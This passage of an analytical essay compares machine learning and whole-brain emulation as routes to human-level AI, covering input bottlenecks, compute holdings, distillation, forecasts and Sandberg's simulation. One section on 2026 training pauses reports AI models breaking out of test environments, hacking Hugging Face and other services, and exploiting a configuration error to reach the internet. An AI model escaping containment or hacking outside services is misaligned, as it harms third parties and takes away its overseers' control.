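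This doesn't show that a well-funded emulation project must fail, because after 2015 the Human Brain Project was hardly trying to build an emulation, and it spread its money across more than a hundred institutions. But Blue Brain is good evidence that computers and modellers can't make up for missing measurements. Its software could generate a plausible circuit, but nobody could check that circuit synapse by synapse against the real one.

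The MICrONS project, by contrast, spent most of its roughly $100 million on the connectome, according to Schons. Researchers can use the project's map and recordings to test any model of the piece of mouse cortex it studied, including models nobody has thought of yet.

Schons's insect budget follows the same approach. Excluding the buffer, 88% of it goes on recordings and connectomes, and almost none on computers. The project would also produce a model that others can test against living insects, for about a sixth of what the Human Brain Project cost. Funders who remember that project will probably want the insect model to pass such a test before they fund a mouse emulation.

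## Judging which organisations are best placed

Some inputs take years to get, however much an organisation pays, so the richest organisation isn't always the best placed. A simple procedure for comparing organisations is:

1. Choose a specific target, such as a model that matches the best available ones, or an emulation of an insect.
2. For each of the five inputs, mark whether the organisation holds enough of it, could buy or copy it within a year, or could do neither.
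3. Estimate how long it would take to get each missing input. The one that takes longest is the one that binds.

If the organisation can fill all its gaps at the same time, it will have everything it needs after

$$T = \max(t_1, \dots, t_5)$$

where $t_i$ is the time needed to get input $i$, and is zero for an input it already holds. Spending more on any input except the slowest doesn't shorten $T$. But if the gaps have to be filled one after another, the times add up. This is common in emulation, because a team must learn to prepare tissue before it can image a brain, and must image the brain before it can trace the neurons.

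One year is a reasonable cut-off for AI hardware. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at significantly higher prices than in its long-term contracts. So a rich AI company can get more chips within a year, but only at a high price.

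### Who holds the inputs for machine learning

The goal in this table is to build a model that would rank among the world's best. The marks are judgments based on the evidence in the rest of this section. "Can buy" includes copying published methods.

| Organisation | Expertise | Algorithms | Data | Hardware | Capital | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Dividing its chips between businesses |
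| OpenAI | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds, mostly rented | Can raise | Hardware |
| Anthropic | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds, mostly rented | Can raise | Hardware |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Holds some | Can buy | Holds | Holds | Can raise | Probably expertise |
| DeepSeek | Holds | Holds | Holds | Cannot get enough | Can raise | Hardware |
| Mistral | Holds | Can buy | Can buy | Can rent some | Cannot raise enough | Capital |
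| Universities | Hold some | Can buy | Can buy | Can rent a little | Cannot raise enough | Capital |
| Rich governments | Cannot hire enough | Can buy | Can buy | Can buy some | Hold | Expertise |

Industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The main reason is probably that companies have most of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculates from the same data that their share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

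OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so the companies that own chips aren't always the ones using them. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers used in December 2025, in H100-equivalents. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million, Epoch's rough figure for all the AI chips in operation at the time.

| Developer | Computing power used | 90% interval | Share of world total |
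|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five developers together used about 38% of the total. The share would be about half if chips took six months to enter service after sale, instead of the three Epoch assumes. The other chips are used for things like recommending posts and advertisements or running smaller companies' models, so a newcomer with enough money could still outbid some of their users.

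Frontier labs don't use most of the world's AI computing power, but this may change. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total, and their computing power grows a third faster than the total each year. They would have about 80% within five years.

The companies also share a weakness that the table of inputs doesn't show. According to Stanford HAI, almost all the computing power behind notable models comes from chips made by a single foundry in Taiwan. Google designs its own chips but doesn't make them, so a war or an earthquake in Taiwan would affect it as well as its rivals.

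#### Google

At the end of 2025, Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world total. Nearly 4 million of these were its own TPU chips. Google DeepMind used only about a third of Google's total, because around half of Google's machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and advertising and search need chips as well. (Some of the cloud half runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers.)

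Google is the only organisation in the table that holds all five inputs, and it could give DeepMind more chips without asking a supplier. But the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026 were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so holding every input doesn't guarantee the best model. The procedure is therefore useful for identifying who can compete, but not for predicting who will win. Google would benefit even if Anthropic won, since it owns part of Anthropic and rents chips to it.

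#### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have the strongest models and fast-growing revenue, so hardware is their main constraint. OpenAI rents all its data centres, which drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic's are Google and Amazon.

Renting let both companies grow faster than they could have by building data centres, but it leaves them dependent on companies that also develop AI. Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's amended share-sale filing includes about $161 billion for equipment leases linked to Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs.

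Capital could become the main constraint later. Anthropic's commitments come to about $895 billion, nearly seven times the cash and short-term investments it held in September. Those holdings could cover the roughly $70 billion due within 12 months, but later payments depend on continued growth. This fits the argument in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

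#### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI built its first Colossus data centre in record time and has the largest known site, Colossus 2, but its models haven't had a comparable lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size.

In May 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. There are two explanations:

- The hardware suited training badly. Bloomberg found delays and mismatched chips when SpaceXAI tried to connect the site to its other data centres, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. In Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the mix of chip types is the key problem. During training, thousands of chips have to finish each step together, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Answering customers' requests takes only a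 few chips at a time, so the mixture matters much less.
- SpaceXAI had too few customers. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* suggests that Grok alone couldn't justify the cost of the site.

Both are probably partly right. The headline claim that Colossus 1 couldn't train Grok is too strong, because xAI trained Grok 3 there. The difficulty must have come with larger runs across newer chips and several sites. Either way, SpaceXAI bought hardware faster than it could use it. More chips wouldn't have solved that, so expertise was probably the limiting factor.

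The deal also shows how much a company that can use hardware will pay for it. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, or roughly $5.70 per H100 per hour, compared with the usual $2. The true rate is somewhat lower because, according to Epoch AI, the deal also includes part of Colossus 2.

#### DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories

In January 2025, DeepSeek, then "under-resourced by Silicon Valley standards" (Fortune, 2026), released a reasoning model that came close to those of the American leaders. Its later reports show that its methods are still strong. Like other Chinese laboratories, it is limited mainly by hardware.

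Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is about a million H100-equivalents, fewer than Anthropic alone used. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Counting them would narrow the gap but almost certainly not close it, since reports suggest that tens or hundreds of thousands of chips are smuggled a year.

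Chinese-made chips can't fill the gap soon. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly three times the figure for Colossus 2.

Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects this to fall to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two shows that Nvidia's total lead in computing power would fall only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

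A change in American export policy could help Chinese laboratories much sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the sale would roughly quadruple the computing power China had at the end of 2025. The Council uses this estimate to argue for keeping export controls. A forecast of DeepSeek's prospects therefore has to include a forecast of American policy, especially because Epoch AI found from more than 1,600 job advertisements that Chinese laboratories still rely on Nvidia.

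#### Mistral, new companies, universities and governments

Mistral, a French company founded by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, has the expertise to train good models but much less money than the leaders. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, about as much as Anthropic spent on computing every 18 days in the third quarter of 2026. Mistral can still serve customers who want a European supplier or a model they can run themselves.

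New companies with famous founders can raise similar sums before they have a product. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 but had no dedicated computing contract by mid-October, according to FutureSearch. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, rents computing power from Google. If these companies find a method that needs far less computing power, the table will be a poor guide to their chances.

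Universities can train respectable models but not the largest ones. An institute at a university in Abu Dhabi developed K2-Horizon. Pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model would cost about $3.4 million in chip rent, assuming DeepSeek-V3's speed per chip and a price of $2 per chip-hour. Grok 4 used about 240 times as much compute. Academics can also work out how to reproduce other people's advances. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

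Governments have money and control permits, electricity and exports, but they employ few of the engineers who can run a large training job. Their hardware is also limited. Britain, Germany and Japan account for only a marginal share of the more than 500 AI supercomputers in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A government that wants influence over frontier AI can probably get it faster by funding or regulating companies than by training its own model. China's government has mostly chosen funding. Its investment funds have put $184 billion into AI companies since 2000, according to an estimate cited by Quartz.

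### Open models and cheap followers

Since January 2026, the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports a gap of six to seven months in hacking and other cyber tasks. In March 2026, Anthropic's top model was 2.7 percentage points ahead of its best Chinese competitor, according to Quartz. These gaps are smaller than we would expect if scarce hardware kept most organisations out, because a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' computing power should then be far behind.

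*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how followers keep up with the leading AI developers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower could make up for such a gap by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on answers from the leaders' models (distillation).

Followers are unlikely to catch up just by inventing better methods. They have good researchers and a strong reason to save compute, but the leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Copying helps, but the leaders can copy too, and they get further ahead while a follower trains its next model.

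Distillation helps followers the most, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model using only about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. The results depend heavily on the size of the new model:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
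|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of the mathematical ability, but on GPQA it scores only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Overall, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage several-fold but doesn't remove it.

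So cheap followers limit what the leaders can charge and give many more people access to strong models. But there is much less reason to think a follower could reach AGI first, because distillation requires a leader's model to learn from. A leader could slow followers by restricting access to its best model. If it also used that model to speed up its own research, a four-month lead might grow. The head of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

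The supply of open models also depends on what a few companies decide. DeepSeek's success led Baidu to release open models. Meta, once the best-known supporter of open models, moved towards closed ones and then said it would eventually release open versions. Releasing open models doesn't necessarily bring in much money. China's six leading AI companies, several of which release open models, earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

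### Who holds the inputs for emulation

The target in this table is an insect emulation that predicts activity, responds correctly to perturbation, behaves and learns. If the target were a mouse, nearly every organisation would have the same gap, because no one has the data. The table also leaves out algorithms, because nobody has reliable rules for lasting plasticity.

| Organisation | Expertise | Data | Hardware | Capital | What binds |
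|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janelia (US) | Holds | Holds wiring, but not matching activity | Holds | Holds | Data |
| Allen Institute (US) | Holds | Holds mouse data, not insect data | Holds | Holds | Data |
| Harvard laboratories | Hold | Share zebrafish data | Hold some | Depend on grants | Capital |
| Google's connectomics team | Holds for tracing, not for tissue | Shares partners' data | Holds computers, not microscopes | Holds | Expertise with tissue |
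| E11 Bio | Holds for barcoding | Cannot buy | Can buy | Depends on donors | Capital |
| Eon Systems | Holds for modelling | Uses public data | Can rent computers | Must raise | Data |
| Chinese institutes | Hold for large simulations and imaging | Cannot buy | Hold | Hold | Data |
| US National Institutes of Health | Pays others | Pays others | Pays others | Holds, but depends on Congress | Steady capital |

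No organisation in the table has everything it would need, but several of them together come close. The male fly connectome needed Janelia for the tissue and proofreading, Google for the tracing software and Cambridge for further expertise, so it makes more sense to judge partnerships than single organisations. Forming a partnership takes time, but much less than learning every skill from scratch.

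**Janelia** is probably best placed to emulate a fly brain. It belongs to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity with a large endowment, so it can employ specialists for many years. Davi Bock's laboratory took the images for FlyWire while it was at Janelia. Janelia would still need to collect recordings and molecular data from flies and then map the wiring of those same flies.

The **Allen Institute** is better placed to emulate a mouse brain. It is a non-profit founded by Jody Allen and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and funded mainly by the Fund for Science and Technology. It helped lead the mapping of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and shares its data openly. Modellers have simulated about 230,000 neurons of that region, only 0.3% of a mouse's neurons.

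**Harvard** laboratories worked with Janelia and Google on the zebrafish whose brain researchers both recorded and scanned. They have rare experience of matching brain structure with activity but, like other university laboratories, they have to keep winning grants.

**Chinese institutes** are strong in brain simulation and brain imaging. Fudan University has run the largest brain simulation, and an institute in Suzhou opened in 2017 with plans for dozens of automated brain-imaging machines. Those machines trace long fibres across a whole mouse brain but don't resolve synapses. Neither has the data for a candidate emulation, though Suzhou's imaging approach could be useful if China decided to scan brains in large numbers.

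The **National Institutes of Health** could bring the other organisations together, as it is doing in its BRAIN CONNECTS programme, but its funding for this work is unsteady. The budget of the BRAIN Initiative, which includes BRAIN CONNECTS, fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. Cuts that large make it hard for a laboratory to plan a ten-year scan.

#### Eon Systems since March 2026

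When Eon showed its virtual fly in March 2026, it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder. It doesn't seem to have announced a new funding round or a step towards the mouse since then. A small company may have good reasons to work quietly, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence by itself.

The number of microscopes needed is a better reason for doubt. Eon built its fly from published parts, but no map of a whole mouse brain exists. The fastest electron microscopes would take about 80 microscope-years to image a mouse brain, so Eon would have needed 40 of them running from the day of the announcement. Expansion microscopy, at the speed demonstrated so far, would have required about 185 ordinary microscopes. Eon would then still have to trace the neurons and fit the model.

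Eon could still produce a mouse-sized simulation by March 2028 by inferring most of the wiring from partial maps, but nobody would know whether that wiring matched any real mouse's.

### Focused research organisations or public science?

Zanichelli and colleagues favour focused research organisations and start-ups because emulation needs large, coordinated engineering projects. University laboratories are badly suited to these because their students and postdoctoral researchers need papers of their own and leave after a few years, taking their practical skills with them. Few departments would promote someone for making a gel 20% more reliable, even if the whole project depended on it.

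A focused research organisation can hire engineers to build a tool and judge them by whether it works. E11 Bio is a good example because protein barcoding needs virus design, tissue chemistry, microscopy and software to work together. Start-ups have the same advantage and can raise more money, but they have a reason to announce results early, as Eon's executives did with their fly emulation.

The weakness of a focused research organisation is its time limit. People who have spent five years learning to preserve brains may disperse when it closes, unless a company or a permanent institute hires them. The long-term funding that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend fits a permanent institute like Janelia better than a project with an end date.

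The case for public science is also strong. Because anyone can download the FlyWire wiring map, a small team could build a fly brain model from it, a start-up could give that model a body, and outsiders could check what the wiring contributed. If one company had owned the map, it would have decided who could test its claims. Many independent laboratories are also more likely to find a missing idea than one organisation with a fixed plan. Critics of the Human Brain Project objected to its narrow focus for a similar reason.

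But public science doesn't automatically produce what an emulation needs. Bock, who is now at the University of Vermont, is building a $19 million pipeline for researchers who have no access to large-scale electron microscopy. The Transmitter reports that he would rather map many smaller samples for comparison than find another "Mount Everest" connectome. Mapping those samples will probably help more biologists than mapping a whole mouse brain would, but it also means that one of the field's most experienced teams will be working on something other than emulation.

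The better choice depends on whether a method is already known. Imaging and tracing have known methods that need engineering, so a focused research organisation should do them faster than scattered laboratories. Nobody knows how to find the rules of plasticity, so funders should back many laboratories with different ideas. In both cases, funders can require the data to be made public.

### Could an AI company start an emulation project?

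An AI company could easily pay for an insect brain emulation, since the proposed $100 million is about what Anthropic spends on computing in a day. AI companies also have computers large enough for a human brain emulation, which the Allen Institute expects to need an entire data centre.

They have also begun to pay for biological data. In October 2026, Meta, Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs put $300 million into a project run by Biohub, the research charity of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. According to CNA's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*, the project will measure how cells respond to changes and use the data to train AI models. The $1.8 billion includes more than $500 million that the US government had already spent on older datasets, so about $1.3 billion is new. That is still more than Schons's rough estimate of $1 billion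 for a first mouse emulation.

The project's rules could suit emulation too. Companies that pay for data can use it privately for a limited time before it becomes public, which gives them a reason to contribute without letting them own the result. But private early access to brain data would probably attract less money, because a connectome has no obvious buyer, whereas cell data may lead to new drugs within a few years.

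Even a well-funded AI company couldn't start work on whole-brain emulation immediately. It could rent computers and hire modellers within months, but it would have to recruit tissue specialists from a field of fewer than 500 people or wait for new staff to learn the work. Even with trained staff, imaging a mouse brain would take years. Anthropic has set up a wet laboratory for biology, and the OpenAI Foundation is giving more than $125 million in grants for biological and medical datasets. Both efforts provide useful experience, but neither provides a team that can preserve and scan a whole brain.

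A company can enter emulation research most quickly by paying organisations that already have the laboratories, which is largely how Google works. Its connectomics team wrote the flood-filling networks and PATHFINDER, helped create the zebrafish benchmark and traced the male fly's neurons, while its partners prepared and imaged the tissue. Google therefore works on both routes, and could expand its emulation work faster than any other AI company.

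However, Google would have less control over emulation than over its own AI models. Its partners have the microscopes and the skills to work with tissue, and they publish their connectomes. An outside team could use those maps without Google's permission, as the people who made flies play video games did. Google also has little commercial reason to expand this work while its cloud customers will pay for every chip it can supply.

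## Estimating which route arrives first

A forecaster can estimate when either route will arrive by extending a measured trend to a target, or by adding up the time the remaining steps should take. Extending trends suits machine learning because developers have years of test scores, though people disagree about which score would amount to AGI. Emulation has a clearer target, but its measured trends cover only parts of the work, so most estimates of its arrival come from adding up the steps.

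The order can be clearer than either date. Let $A$ be the year in which machine learning produces AGI, and $E$ the year of the first human emulation. For any year $t$,

$$P(E < A) \leq P(E < t) + P(A > t)$$

because emulation can come first only if it arrives before $t$ or AGI arrives after $t$. Someone who gives emulation a 2% chance before 2040, and AGI a 90% chance, can therefore give emulation at most a 12% chance of coming first, however uncertain the later decades are.

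### Measured progress in machine learning

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* and later updates, METR estimated this horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3.6 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026.

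If the horizon was $h_0$ at time $t_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, it reaches a length $H$ at

$$t = t_0 + d \log_2 (H/h_0).$$

METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Several later estimates are close to four months. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, these rates give:

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks (167 working hours) | Year-long tasks (2,000 working hours) |
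|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | late 2027 |
| 4 months | spring 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | late 2029 |

The choice of doubling time changes the last column by only about two years, while forecasts of AGI differ by more than twenty. So most of the disagreement must be about whether a long horizon on these tasks would mean AGI. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear scoring rules, unlike much office work, and few employers would accept a 50% success rate. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the starting point is only approximate.

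Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines more than 40 benchmarks, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. No score on the index corresponds to AGI, so it can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, but it can show whether progress is slowing. There was no sign of a slowdown by September, as the index rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra, compared with Epoch's average of 14 to 15 since 2024.

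### Forecasts of AGI

The 2026 forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. Clark forecast an AI system that builds its own successor, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has a target date for an automated AI researcher. The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions on general AI, each with a fixed list of tests to pass. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions).

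| Source | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | An AI system builds its successor with no human involvement. | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | The company has an automated AI researcher. | March 2028 (a target) |
| Metaculus, easier question | A "weakly general" system passes tests of conversation, mathematics and game playing. | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | A general system passes harder tests, including one of robotics. | October 2032 |
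| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Its experts gave that an 80% chance, so their answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an overall median later than that. But the definition of AGI is extremely demanding, since a single occupation in which AI fell short would postpone the date. The Institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

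Doing most intellectual work at human level is easier than outperforming strong professionals in every intellectual occupation, but probably harder than passing Metaculus's first list of tests, because people can train a system for a fixed list. A median date in the early to mid-2030s seems reasonable for this milestone, with a substantial chance that it comes much later.

### What could slow machine learning

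Training compute has grown 5-fold per year, but may slow to about 3.3-fold once training runs stop getting longer. The capability model by Ho and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this would matter. If compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the frontier score rises by

$$0.168 \ln g + 0.297$$

per year, where the second term comes from better methods and data. The rise is 0.57 for $g = 5$ and 0.50 for $g = 3.3$, so progress would slow by about 12%. With no growth in compute at all, it would roughly halve. This probably understates the effect, because developers need compute to find and test better methods.

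#### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold then, but OpenAI later said it had restarted its largest run on 28 August. OpenAI acknowledged that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic also said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

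OpenAI paused frontier training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but other news agencies gave 20 September, which fits an 11-day pause.) During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found unknown software vulnerabilities, escaped from isolated environments and reached the internet. OpenAI has since fixed these weaknesses and barred internet access during frontier training, but more incidents seem likely as models get better at finding such weaknesses.

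Anthropic then announced a longer delay. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident caused the delay, and that it is very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller research runs continue, that more than 100 employees are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who have already moved, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

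These pauses matter a lot for competition between companies but have little effect on which route arrives first. If time horizons double every four months, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, yet by November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the two best models on Epoch's index. The pauses matter more as evidence that companies will stop training when they are worried enough, which makes a longer halt easier to imagine.

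### Dates for emulation

In his 2026 essay, Schons expects a well-validated emulation of an insect or a larval fish between 2029 and 2034. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a generic human one by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic. His error range adds another 20 to 50 years for the human emulation, which could delay it until nearly 2100.

The Allen Institute also gives three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, and "a few decades" for a human. This estimate isn't independent, because Anton Arkhipov, a researcher at the institute, co-authored the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the project Schons led.

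The size of finished connectomes gives a rough check on these dates. Finished connectomes grew from 300 neurons in 1986 to about 166,700 in 2026, which is nine doublings in 40 years. A human brain is another 19 doublings away. At the old pace, researchers would finish its connectome around 2110. To finish it by 2048, they would need a doubling about every 14 months. The trend is unreliable because it rests on a few projects in different species, and tracing software has improved a lot recently, but finishing by the late 2040s would clearly still require much faster progress.

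#### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, took a more systematic approach. He assumed that emulation needs affordable hardware, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The slowest of these sets the date:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\, T_{\text{scanning}},\, T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

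He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 100,000 times:

- The level of detail centres on detailed models of neurons' electrical behaviour, which was the consensus of the 2007 workshop.
- The budget for computing is between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
- The price of computing follows a curve fitted to historical data, which eventually levels off.
- Serious work on scanning starts at some point in the 30 years after 2014 and takes about ten more years, give or take ten.
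- The neuroscience starts at the same time but has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

| Assumption about computing prices | Median date | Middle half of dates | Runs in which hardware never becomes good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off (main estimate) | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| Levels off, using an older dataset | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Improves exponentially without limit | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Not given |

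All the dates count only the runs in which emulation eventually succeeds. In the main estimate, the chance of success before 2040 is 2.4%.

In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the assumption that computing costs would approach a floor by about 2040. When Sandberg removed the floor, the median arrival date for emulation moved 51 years later, not earlier as might be expected, because his exponential curve followed the slower long-term trend instead of the rapid progress after 2000.

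Hardware was the last input to arrive in 56% of the main runs of Sandberg's model. That now looks wrong for emulations at the level of detail he thought most likely, since about 45,000 H100s could probably run one today. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion would rent them for 15 months. Updating the model would bring its dates forward, but they would then depend mostly on how long the neuroscience takes, which Sandberg says is the hardest part to estimate. He also says the results largely combine his own guesses.

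### Comparing the dates

Emulation is most likely to come first if AGI takes as long as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect. The table splits their forecast and Sandberg's main estimate into three periods.

| Period | AGI by machine learning | Human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2050 | 40% | about 20% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 40% | about 70% |
| After 2100 or never | 20% | about 10% |

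Suppose the two dates are independent, and that either route is equally likely to win if both arrive in the same period. Then

$$P(E < A) = 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.08 + 0.28 + 0.02) = 0.45.$$

On the slowest of these AGI forecasts, the two routes are almost equally likely to arrive first. But this calculation assumes that emulation eventually works. If it fails in 20% of cases, as in Sandberg's runs, the chance that emulation arrives first falls to 36%. The comparison also sets a much harder target for machine learning than for emulation. No single person outperforms strong professionals in every occupation, so an emulation of an ordinary human wouldn't meet the Institute's definition of AGI.

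Emulation is much less likely to come first under an easier definition of AGI and faster forecasts. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2040, Sandberg's 2.4% implies at most a 22% chance that emulation comes first. That upper limit assumes emulation comes first in every case where AGI doesn't arrive before 2040. Roughly 10% seems a fair estimate.

### The older case for emulation first

Emulation once seemed the more certain route. The steps that Sandberg and Bostrom listed in 2008 required no theory of intelligence, and computing was getting cheaper at a predictable rate, so it seemed possible to estimate when emulation would arrive.

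Hanson made the strongest case that emulation would arrive first. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he expected emulations within roughly a century, whereas at past rates of progress, ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. He discounted impressive demonstrations of AI because earlier ones had impressed people just as much. His *Why Age of Em Will Happen* adds that machines gain on people partly because computers keep improving and brains don't. Emulations would run on the same computers, so AI wouldn't have that advantage over emulations.

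Progress in machine learning since 2012 has weakened this case. That year, a neural network trained on graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers then improved such networks largely by adding data and compute. Clark's list of later milestones includes passing a bar exam in 2023 and gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Developers did all this without a theory of intelligence, so machine learning shares what had seemed to be emulation's special advantage.

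Over the same period, researchers finished the connectome of a fly but still have not emulated a worm, even though they got the computers they were waiting for. Knowing the order of the steps helped much less than knowing how to do them would have, because the listed steps turned out to contain unsolved problems, especially how to work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

Defenders can fairly reply that emulation has had only a tiny fraction of AI's funding, so its slow progress is little evidence of what a serious effort could achieve. That is a good reason not to call emulation impossible, but it doesn't support the forecast that emulation will arrive first. Machine learning attracted money because, unlike emulation, it had useful products early on.

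Hanson favored emulation less strongly by the time GPT-3 was in the news. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, he guessed that emulation was only "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. Even in his original scenario, the gap after emulation would be short in calendar time. He imagined an economy of emulations that doubled every month, so ten more doublings might take only ten months, though fast emulations would experience those months as centuries.

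### How soon emulation could follow AGI

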